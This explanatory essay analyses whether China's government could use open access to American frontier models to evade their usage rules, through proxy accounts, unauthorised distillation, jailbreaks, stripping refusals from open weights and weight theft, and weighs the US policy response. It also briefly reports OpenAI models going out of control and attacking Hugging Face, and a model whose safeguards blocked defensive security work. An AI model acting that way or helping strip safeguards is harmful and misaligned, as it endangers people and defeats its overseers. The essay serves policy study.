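# Would China's government use open access to Western frontier AI to escape its safety restrictions?

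## What open access means and how a state could use it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build many of them and sell access over the internet to almost anyone who signs up and pays. The companies also limit what customers may do with the models and build technical barriers to enforce those limits. One debate in AI policy is whether the Chinese state would use or copy these models and ignore the limits. If it would, Western companies might have reason to sell access less freely, and the US government might have reason to extend its export controls (the rules that require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technology go to foreigners). The value of international rules on AI would also be less clear.

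Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, bars customers from using its Claude models to design weapons or to write software for targeting and fire control. It also bars using them for facial recognition, battlefield management, predictive policing or tracking people without their consent. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want several of these things. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines the PLA's published requests for proposals and finds requests for software to support targeting decisions, for facial and gait recognition, and for tools to generate deepfakes. CSET connects the recognition systems partly with guarding military sites, but Anthropic's ban on facial recognition is not limited to mass surveillance.

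The US military has also clashed with an AI company over limits on how its models can be used. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) recounts that Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department refused any limit beyond the law. President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic may tailor its standard restrictions for certain government customers. The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic whose terms it could dispute, but the PLA has none, so it would have to bypass the company. What happens to the restrictions depends on how it does so.

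### Limits on paper, in the model and on the server

"Open" has two easily confused meanings in this debate. With **open access**, the company keeps the model on servers it controls or rents, and customers send in requests and receive answers. Software does this through an interface called an API. With **open weights**, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, the numbers that encode what it learned, and anyone can download, run and change the model. Claude is open only in the first sense. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) describes the API as a doorway open to anyone with a subscription. This slightly overstates its availability, because Anthropic does not sell commercial access in China, but it is close to how the service works elsewhere.

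**Usage rules** are the provider's terms on who may use a model and for what. On their own they are only a contract. **Safeguards** are the technical measures that enforce limits, and they sit in two different places. (Usage rules and safeguards together make up a model's safety restrictions.)

Some safeguards are part of the model itself. During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it refuses certain requests, such as those for help with a nerve agent. Any copy of the weights keeps this tendency to refuse until someone trains it out.

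The other safeguards exist only on the server, so they work only when traffic passes through a machine that the provider monitors. Classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for forbidden content, can block an exchange as it happens. Staff and automated systems watch accounts for suspicious patterns. Sign-up checks try to establish who the customer is. Anthropic says that if it suspects a violation, it may issue a warning, slow or limit service, or suspend or terminate access.

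Two arrangements with the Pentagon show how much a developer's control depends on who runs the model. *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI itself runs and updates the classifiers. The company says this lets it check independently that the military is staying within the agreed limits, and it rules out putting its models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field. By contrast, Axios, in *Anthropic* (2026), reported a court filing in which Anthropic said that it has no visibility into its models, and no kill switch, once the Pentagon has deployed them. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, since it was fighting the government's charge that it meddles in military operations, but the technical claim is what one would expect of a model running on somebody else's closed network. The remaining limits there are the contract and whatever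 refusals the model learned in training. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a podcast that he feared a refusal in the middle of an operation.

Who can monitor a model's use also depends on whose server handles the requests. Amazon's cloud business resells Claude, and requests made that way go to Amazon, not Anthropic. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that Amazon promises its customers not to share their prompts or the model's answers with the developer. Anthropic may therefore see little or nothing of that traffic, which leaves Amazon to monitor it.

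### Five ways in

**A false identity on the hosted service.** Chinese users who cannot buy Claude directly can use a proxy service, a reseller that passes on requests and hides who sent them. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed different customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. CNAS found resellers trading openly on Chinese shopping platforms, where the largest Claude seller had over 50,000 transactions.

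A proxy defeats the identity checks and obscures the usage patterns that monitoring relies on. It cannot hide the prompt, because the model needs the prompt to produce an answer. The trained refusals and the classifiers therefore still apply to every request, and a user who wants something forbidden has to get past them as well. The state gets only the model's answers, through a connection that may stop working at any time. Military use has a further drawback, because every question goes to an American company's computers. An officer might accept that for translation or routine code, but it is hard to imagine one accepting it for a target list.

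**Lawful use through a foreign subsidiary.** Whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country may sign up under its own name depends first on the provider. Anthropic bars such subsidiaries as well as customers in China, but that is one company's policy. According to CNAS, the US Commerce Department does not currently treat answers delivered through an API as a controlled item under export law, so the subsidiary can be an ordinary customer where the provider's terms allow it.

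On this route every restriction stays in force, and identity checks work better than they do against a proxy because the provider knows who its customer is. The state gets only the answers the company hands over, while the model itself stays in an American data centre. CNAS notes that a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to cooperate with the security services, so such a handover is quite possible.

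**Distillation** means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects its answers and trains the student to produce similar text. Where possible, the developer also collects the teacher's chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights. Companies routinely distill their own models, and some sell tools for it. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms. Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of unauthorised distillation, involving over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

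While the developer is collecting answers, it faces the same barriers as any other user with a false identity. Those barriers do not apply to the finished student, which runs on its owner's machines, where the teacher's provider cannot run classifiers, suspend accounts or record what users ask. It is less certain that the student also lacks the teacher's refusals. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, thinks such models are unlikely to keep the safeguards. Just Security, a law and policy site, says only that the safeguards do not necessarily transfer. The student may also be weaker than its teacher. At first it belongs to the company that trained it, so the state would have to buy it, order the company to hand it over or, if the company publishes the weights, download it.

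**Downloading open weights** is the easiest route and requires no false identity. The developer's licence may forbid military use, but the model doesn't run on the developer's servers, so the developer can't tell who is breaking the terms. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but the state can modify the model to change them. The state also keeps a complete copy that nobody can withdraw. It can't get the strongest American models this way, because the companies don't release their weights.

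Chinese developers publish their models, and the PLA has shown interest in them. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, cites one procurement document for a system built on DeepSeek that would command clusters of unmanned vehicles. If that is typical, a Chinese officer looking for a model without American restrictions may well start with a Chinese one. Western models would then contribute only what the Chinese developer had already learned from them.

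**Stealing the weights.** Theft is the most extreme case, because the state gets the frontier model itself and the provider loses all control over that copy. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a study of how companies could prevent it. RAND focused on the weights because they are the end product of all the expensive work of building a model. At the time, reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs. Besides the weights, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

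RAND concludes that someone with the weights could readily abuse the model "without restrictions or monitoring". A thief who stole Claude's weights would escape monitoring immediately, but would still have to remove the model's trained refusals to escape its restrictions. The thief would also get no later versions, and would need a lot of chips to run the model for many users at once.

RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites describe leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral, which are quite different from a state operation against a guarded data centre. Frontier models take up terabytes, which makes it easier to notice someone transferring a copy out. However, RAND reserves the highest of its five security levels for defences that could plausibly stop the most capable states,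 and the first revision of a detailed standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dates only from 2026.

| Route | Usage rules | Server-side safeguards | Trained refusals | What the state ends up holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | Broken at sign-up | Still screen each prompt; identity checks fail | In force | Answers, until the next ban |
| Foreign subsidiary | Binding on the subsidiary | In force | In force | Answers the subsidiary passes on |
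| Unauthorised distillation | Broken during collection | Apply during collection only | May not carry over | An imitation, if the developer shares it |
| Open weights | Licence only | None | Present, but removable | A full copy of a published model |
| Stolen weights | No practical force | None | Present, but removable | A full copy of the frontier model |

### Where the worry can fail

For the worry to justify closing off access, several things have to be true, and they can fail separately.

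The state would have to be willing to use open access this way, but most of the accusations concern other actors. A White House memo of April 2026, which CNAS quotes, blames "foreign entities, principally based in China". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* describes the same memo as accusing "China-backed actors", which is a stronger charge. Anthropic's accusation names companies. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a paper in which members of a PLA unit distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code. Evidence of a company cutting corners, an officer publishing an experiment or a government giving an order is only weak evidence of the other two.

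The state also has to gain something it would otherwise lack. Stolen weights would give it everything the model can do. Distillation gives it only part of that, and how much is disputed. The gain also depends on what Chinese developers could build unaided. If they were a few months from matching the model anyway, even a large transfer of skill could bring only a small military gain.

The state must then get past the restrictions. These mostly hold when it uses a hosted model, but mostly fail once it has a model on its own machines. It is less clear whether they survive distillation, because some refusals may be copied unintentionally along with the model's other behavior. Even losing all of Anthropic's restrictions would change little if the PLA would otherwise use a domestic model that never had them.

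Finally, someone must be able to stop the state from using the model without giving up too much. Tighter identity checks could hinder false accounts and the distillation that depends on them, but they do nothing about weights that are already public. Preventing theft depends on a company's security staff, whoever its customers are. If determined users get through anyway, shutting out ordinary Chinese customers costs companies revenue and adds very little safety, however harmful the PLA's use of the model would be.

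## The case that China would copy the models and ignore their rules

The argument for selling American models less freely does not require that the Chinese government ordered anyone to copy them. The government only has to want what the copies can do and be able to get them from the companies that made them. In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. The Chinese state wants the capabilities of frontier models for its armed forces, its security services and its economy.
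2. Chinese developers have too little computing power to keep up with those models on their own.
3. Open access to American models gives them a cheap substitute for the computing power they lack.
4. Chinese law and military-civil fusion (the policy of joining civilian and military research) let the state draw on whatever the companies obtain.
5. The copy carries no foreign usage rules.
6. The United States and its AI companies should therefore narrow access.

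The White House, CNAS and Anthropic all made large parts of this case in 2026. So did Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser now at the American Enterprise Institute, in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026). He accepts less of the case than the others do.

### How the steps fit together

Most of the evidence that the Chinese state wants frontier AI concerns its goals. US intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, as Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute notes in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on US-China AI competition, adds that PLA strategists see "intelligentization" as their way to catch up with the US military and eventually pass it.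 It also warns that powerful AI could remove a limit on repression in China, because authoritarian governments have always needed people to do the watching and arresting.

Khawam cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 estimating that the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14 percent. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic campaigns for stricter chip controls, but some Chinese AI executives also name the chip shortage as a main constraint.

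Copying helps with this shortage because much of the cost of training a model goes into finding out what works. A developer has its model attempt a hard problem many times, checks which attempts succeeded, and trains the model on those. A weak model rarely succeeds, so the developer uses a lot of computing power on failed attempts. A stronger teacher model can supply good solutions straight away. It can also grade the student's attempts, which is valuable when checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it. CNAS's example of such a task is converting a whole codebase to another programming language without breaking any features.

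The teacher does all this work in data centres that the Chinese developer does not have to supply, so the developer can use its own chips for other things. CNAS adds that the gain spreads to other Chinese developers, who can distill from the first developer's models without using an American service.

Copying only partly substitutes for advanced chips, though. When Anthropic accused the three Chinese developers in February 2026, it also wrote that extraction at scale requires such chips. So copying lets a developer do more with scarce chips, but a developer with hardly any could do little with the answers it collected. This is why Anthropic treats chip controls and limits on model access as two parts of one policy.

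Anthropic's 2028 paper also describes Chinese developers using American models as tools in their own AI research, which involves no copying. A provider that looks for users harvesting answers in bulk might easily miss this, because a researcher debugging a training run looks much like any other programmer.

The argument extends from companies to the state partly because Chinese law requires organisations to cooperate with the security services. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese companies find such demands hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. Anthropic therefore bars foreign subsidiaries, which it defines as organisations more than half owned by companies from China or another unsupported country. This reasoning would apply whether or not engineers at DeepSeek want to help the PLA.

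Military-civil fusion is a less coercive path, because the armed forces can buy what civilian companies develop. Khawam cites CSET's study of nearly 3,000 AI-related PLA contracts, which found that the policy creates regular pathways from commercial laboratories into military and intelligence work.

A copied model is almost certainly free of the original provider's terms and monitoring. It is less certain that the copy also lacks the refusals trained into the original. Among the accusers, Anthropic expects the refusals to get lost in the copying, while the White House alleges that the copiers removed protections on purpose.

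In one example, Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. If that is right, the resulting models still have restrictions, but ones that reflect Chinese censorship.

### What the White House alleged

The US government made its version of this argument in a White House memo of 23 April 2026, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*, usually called NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent it to the heads of federal agencies. He wrote that foreign entities were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American frontier models. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and used jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its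 safeguards) to expose proprietary information.

Eadicicco (2026), in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*, quotes Kratsios as writing that the campaigns let these actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models and undo the mechanisms that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". So he was worried about Chinese political bias in the copies as well as weapons and hacking.

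According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, Kratsios also acknowledged that the copies do not fully replicate the originals, but let foreign companies release products that perform comparably on select benchmarks at lower cost. People who cite the memo tend to leave out this concession, which makes his claim much narrower than saying that China has obtained America's frontier models.

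American officials made stronger accusations over the following months. Fedasiuk writes that in July, after Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". Kratsios then accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection.

In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) quotes the agencies as calling the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (SecureWorld, 2026) reports that they named six companies and described distillation as the "critical core" of how those companies develop models.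 That description is in some tension with Kratsios's concession about select benchmarks, although the agencies were describing how much the companies rely on copying, and Kratsios was describing how good the results are.

### Why the timing matters

CNAS and Anthropic both think that help to Chinese developers will matter more now than it would have a few years ago, because AI models have started to do part of the work of building the next models. CNAS mentions that MiniMax, one of the three developers Anthropic accused, says its M2.7 model assisted in its own training.

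Suppose that copying saves a Chinese developer three months. If models improve at a steady pace, the developer stays three months ahead of where it would have been. But if the better model also makes the developer's researchers twice as productive, they make as much progress in the next three months as they would have made in six, and the stronger model they produce speeds up their work again.

American developers benefit from the same loop, and they have more chips. Anthropic argues that more computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better training methods, which let developers get more out of their computing power. A lead could therefore grow without any new measures to protect it. Anthropic worries that Chinese developers might enter this period only a few months behind.

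Anthropic's paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When American companies release a major advance that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models trail by a few months, and Beijing compensates by deploying them faster and selling them cheaply abroad. Anthropic puts the present American lead at "at least several months", so it is claiming that policy could multiply that lead within two years. Anthropic wrote these scenarios to support a set of policies, and it offers no model or calculation behind the 12 to 24 months.

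Anthropic's best example of the value of a lead comes from computer security. In April 2026 it gave a limited group of partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and chain them together by itself. With its help, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A lead of even a few months gives defenders time to fix such flaws. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it and could have broken further into American infrastructure.

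The argument from timing also gives providers a reason to close access even after so much copying. A copied model goes out of date as quickly as the frontier moves, so a developer needs to keep copying. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Nobody can take back what MiniMax learned from the old model, but a provider might still keep MiniMax from copying the next one.

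### Where the holders part

Kratsios's remark about incomplete copies is compatible with Anthropic's description of "near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost" and with the CNAS view that copying makes China "an even faster follower". A copy can be clearly worse than the original and still keep its maker within a few months of the frontier. The disagreement is about how far behind Chinese developers would be without copying.

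Anthropic says that smuggled or offshore chips and illicit access to models keep Chinese labs close to the frontier, although it also credits their talent. Fedasiuk gives more credit to the labs' own research. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mainly to a change in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts), and he calls Moonshot's work on swarms of AI agents homegrown. He concludes that stopping the attacks would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. CNAS and Khawam, who both want sanctions, admit that outsiders cannot measure the gain precisely.

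This affects how much anyone should give up to close access. If Anthropic is right, closing access and tightening chip controls together could gain a year or more. On Fedasiuk's account they would gain less time, though he doesn't estimate how much.

People who hold this view also disagree about what the offence is. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as extracting a model's capabilities at scale, through unauthorised access, to develop AI for a foreign adversary or for anyone under its jurisdiction or direction. Every company in China is under Beijing's jurisdiction, so this definition applies to them without proof that the government took part in the copying. It would not cover a French company that set up the same fake accounts to build its own model.

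CNAS contrasts its wording with that of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Forum's definition can apply to malicious actors from anywhere, and it describes the practice as transferring a model's capabilities without its safety measures. The loss of the safeguards is therefore part of the definition, although it is one of the points in dispute.

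Fedasiuk argues that every AI developer distills and that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He would instead punish fraud, meaning the use of invented identities and purpose-built systems to get around a provider's controls. By that standard, a Chinese developer that learned from models whose makers had deliberately left them open would be competing fairly.

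His security case is also different, and he says little in it about the PLA. He worries that Chinese companies take the results of expensive American research and give them away, which undercuts American firms in markets where price matters most. He also lists hidden flaws planted in model weights, user data that becomes subject to Chinese intelligence law, and help to malicious actors. Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that the Chinese military gains anything from copied models.

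### What they would do about it

These authors want to narrow access for particular users, mostly by punishing those who get around the limits. None of them proposes that American companies stop selling hosted models to the public.

Kratsios committed the administration to sharing information about the campaigns with AI companies, helping them coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The last commitment imposes no penalties. In Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Khawam defends leaving penalties undecided, because a president who can choose whether to impose sanctions can use that choice in bargaining.

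CNAS wants American companies to detect the campaigns together and the government to deter them. Its detection plan adapts a system that technology companies already use against terrorist content. Each company would turn suspicious prompts into hashes, which are digital fingerprints that do not reveal the text, and add them to a shared database. If the same hashes turned up at several companies, they would know that a campaign was running. CNAS also asks the government to confirm that antitrust and privacy law allow this, and asks the National Security Agency to help identify who is behind the accounts.

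To deter the campaigns, CNAS would first have the Commerce Department put the proxy services on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled items. Since the department does not treat a model's answers as a controlled item, CNAS also wants an emergency order from the president, backed later by legislation, that would forbid American companies to serve designated foreign actors. If Chinese developers continued the campaigns anyway, CNAS would have the government cut them off from the American financial system.

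Khawam's plan also escalates in stages but begins with the developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would first go on the Entity List, then lose access to American cloud computing for AI training, and face full financial sanctions only if they kept copying. He wants the US government to say at each stage what the companies could do to get the penalties lifted.

Anthropic asks policymakers to close the gaps in chip controls, make clear in law that distillation attacks are illegal and punish them, and promote exports of American AI to the rest of the world. Wider exports would make the law against distillation attacks harder to enforce, because American companies would have more resellers and foreign subsidiaries to check.

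Fedasiuk makes four proposals. He first wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, or a similar independent body to develop the ability to verify accusations itself. So far, the evidence against particular companies has come from the accusers' own investigations, which he considers a poor basis for sanctions. His other proposals are for the government to sanction developers caught in fraud, require American services to disclose which models they are built on, and support American open-weight models that can compete with the Chinese ones.

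That last proposal would widen access, since the PLA could download an American open-weight model as easily as anyone else. Fedasiuk has in mind models somewhat behind the frontier, which limits what the United States would give away. Still, he ranks market share above keeping such models from China. He also puts the main responsibility for stopping extraction on the American companies, whose APIs he calls "embarrassingly porous". He thinks companies that want the government to treat their models' answers as strategic assets should first check who is buying them.

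### Which premises are matters of fact

The five premises are factual claims, though some are much easier to check than others. Procurement records can show what the Chinese armed forces want and which models they buy. Analysts can estimate how many advanced chips Chinese developers have, including those they smuggle in or rent abroad, although the people involved have strong reasons to hide them.

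Researchers could test whether copying is a cheap substitute by comparing a model trained on another model's answers with an otherwise identical one trained without them. CNAS estimates that this comparison would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the scale of a current frontier model, so the evidence has to come from smaller experiments and indirect signs.

Anyone can read what Chinese law allows the state to demand, but how often officials use those powers on AI companies matters more and is harder to find out. Researchers can more easily settle whether refusals survive copying, by sending the same dangerous requests to the teacher and student models and comparing the answers. The argument from timing is a forecast, but it depends on how much faster AI developers work when they use their best models, which can be measured now.

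Only the conclusion, that the United States and its companies should narrow access, is a judgement about costs and benefits.

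## The case that the danger is overstated and closing access costs too much

Many critics of the American response accept that Chinese developers broke the rules on a large scale, but they doubt that copying models through distillation gives China much, and they think the remedies could do more harm than the copying. Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026) makes this case in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. He cites Anthropic's figures without disputing them and agrees that the distillation campaigns call for a response. But he objects that American policymakers are calling distillation theft, and considering new restrictions on that basis, before anyone knows how much it adds to the danger.

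### Fraud rather than theft

Sokhansanj questions whether distillation is theft, since theft means taking something that belongs to someone else. Copyright can protect a model's source code, but a distiller never sees the code or the model's weights, and American law does not count an AI system as the author of its answers. The AI companies haven't alleged patent infringement. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and anyone with an account can read a model's ordinary answers.

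Sokhansanj allows that a trade secret claim would look different if distillers obtained a model's full hidden chains of thought, but he sees no evidence of that. Nathan Lambert, another sceptic and an American researcher who builds open models, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillers do get the hidden reasoning out of the API, because the answers would be very hard to train on without it. If Lambert is right, trade secret law may reach further than Sokhansanj thinks.

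Sokhansanj would rather use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking a service's terms has generally not been enough to violate the act. But providers often cut off users they suspect of distilling, and the act may cover users who get around that block with a false identity. This is close to Fedasiuk's proposal to punish fraud but not distillation itself.

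Treating a model's answers as the provider's property would affect people who have nothing to do with China, because the provider could control what American competitors and academics learned from those answers. Sokhansanj thinks this would concentrate AI in a few companies that themselves learned from public text and open-source software.

He wants policymakers to decide which problem they are solving. If the problem is false accounts, companies can share information about them, and the government can promise not to treat that as an antitrust violation. If the problem is the spread of dangerous capabilities, he wants CAISI to first study whether distillation improves those capabilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether models that anyone can already download would help just as much. He would support stronger measures if the study found a serious risk.

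His main evidence for doubt is that Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers, against 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. This is suggestive, but Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of copying its models too.

Waiting for a study also has a downside. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, Peter Wildeford and Bearman concede that the size of the transfer is "unclear and disputed". They still want penalties now, because copying currently costs the copiers almost nothing and they, like CNAS and Anthropic, expect any gain to compound.

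### What a state with its own models would gain

Sending military questions to an American company has drawbacks, so a restricted American model would be worth using only if it were much better than a domestic one.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that China has "more than ample" technology for its national security needs (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). He was talking mainly about chips, but two months later he made a similar point about models. He said that Anthropic should offer Mythos, its restricted cybersecurity model, as a service, since "open models are available anyhow" (Julio Franco, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI*). Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 had just come third on one independent index of model capability, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

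But Huang's argument covers only direct use. Wildeford and Bearman point out that the PLA asks for tools built on DeepSeek's models, so it could benefit from copying without opening an account. Holding back Mythos can also give defenders more time, though Anthropic expects equally capable models to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, also argues that the fear is exaggerated, because Chinese models are still behind American ones. Qian notes that evaluations have consistently shown this gap over the past year, while people in Washington keep describing China as catching up. None of them had a clear answer when asked how large a lead would be enough. Huang, by contrast, thinks restrictions are futile because Chinese models are already good. Both could be right if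 the models are good enough for most military work but well short of the frontier.

Huang accepts some limits. In The Indian Express' *‘Free AI is great’*, he defends distillation as a form of learning but says AI companies should face consequences for breaking contracts. He has also told Congress that national security must set the boundaries for exports.

### How much Chinese engineering explains

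Several AI developers think Washington overestimates how much copying has contributed to China's progress. One of them, Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, bases this argument in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* on how developers train a modern model. After the model has learned from a huge body of text, the developer shows it worked solutions to imitate. Answers from the model being copied are most useful at this stage. The developer then switches to reinforcement learning, using problems whose answers a program can check.

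Beren says the big gains come in this last stage, where the model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's solutions are of little use as training data. The copied solutions mainly help the model get started, and it can start without them. DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 reasoning model without any worked solutions, and the method succeeded, though less efficiently. Beren thinks developers are usually held back by other difficulties, such as building enough varied practice problems and stopping the model from cheating on them.

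American developers need worked solutions too, and they pay companies such as Scale and Mercor to have human experts write them. Chinese developers copy partly because it is cheaper. The investor Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs, reports in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that China has no comparable industry. One team had tried Chinese suppliers and found the quality poor. Xu thinks China could build one fairly easily if developers needed it, and that companies like ByteDance and Xiaomi already have plenty of data from their other businesses. He therefore expects a cut-off to be a temporary setback, mostly for independent labs such as Moonshot and MiniMax.

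Lambert is less dismissive of the copying. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he calls DeepSeek's use of Claude negligible but estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, used about 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage of training, so that much data could have made a real difference. He still doubts that it was crucial, and by August he thought distillation was losing importance as developers did more reinforcement learning.

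He also thinks Anthropic's Fable 5, released on 9 June, probably came too late to have helped train Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July. Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot was copying Fable is therefore weaker evidence that copying explains K3's quality, though any copying could still help Moonshot's next model.

The best reply is that Chinese developers are short of computing power, and Beren admits that training without copied solutions takes more of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that developers with the most computing power made many of the field's notable advances, so those with less are unlikely to make up the difference through cleverer methods. Lambert more or less agrees that computing power is the bottleneck. He considers distillation almost impossible to stop and thinks that restricting chip sales would do far more than trying to stop it.

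### Who bears the cost of barriers

In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert argues that rules against distillation would mostly hurt people who obey them. He believes most American start-ups and research groups with limited resources have distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree. A vague law would leave them unsure whether they were breaking it, while Chinese developers would probably keep distilling. He also fears rules that make it legally risky to use Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Western academics and small companies rely on those models, and he thinks American replacements would take more than six months.

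Determined copiers can get round access barriers. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign actors have been buying logs of conversations that other people held with American models through legitimate accounts. Identity checks don't stop this, because the account holders are who they claim to be. Tom Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, compares the White House's plans with the measures that failed to stop 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft, though he thinks the threat is serious and wants tighter chip controls.

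Restrictions on access have already hurt ordinary customers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes a European Commission spokesman warning that such measures must not discriminate against partners. Catherine Thorbecke's *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (2026) recounts that Anthropic, trying to find forbidden users, also put hidden code in its programming tool to track where users were, then withdrew it after complaints about privacy.

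Safeguards can also block the people they are meant to protect. In July, OpenAI models that had gone out of control attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a CNBC story reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, but the model's safeguards couldn't identify its work as defensive. The company switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and contained the attack quickly.

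Defenders of tighter access can answer that most of these harms come from measures they haven't proposed. CNAS and Khawam want to punish particular companies and resellers, and Wildeford and Bearman want light identity checks, mainly for customers who buy in bulk. A barrier can also be useful without stopping every copier if it makes copying slower and more expensive. This is a good answer to Lambert's worry about academics, but the June order shows that a government may impose much less targeted restrictions than its advisers recommend.

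Lambert himself wants American companies to stop users from jailbreaking their APIs. He would call such jailbreaking "abuse" so that distillation in general isn't stigmatized.

### Who supplies the evidence

The companies that report the copying compete with the models they say resulted from it. Anthropic itself counted the exchanges, attributed the accounts to particular Chinese developers, and described what those developers wanted. Outsiders cannot check these findings because they cannot inspect its logs. Anthropic would also gain customers if the government responded by keeping cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

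The Little Tech Association, a new group of nearly 200 American start-ups, made this objection in July 2026 when it asked President Trump not to cut off Chinese open-weight models. One member, start-up founder Suhail Doshi, says in Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* that a ban would shut down hundreds of companies and "would be great for Anthropic". Sokhansanj warns against policies that put AI companies' commercial interests above the public's, and Lambert fears regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms that lobbied for them.

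Anthropic's interest is a reason for caution about claims that require more judgement, such as how much the copying helped and how far behind the Chinese developers would be without it. It is no reason to think that Anthropic invented the 24,000 accounts.

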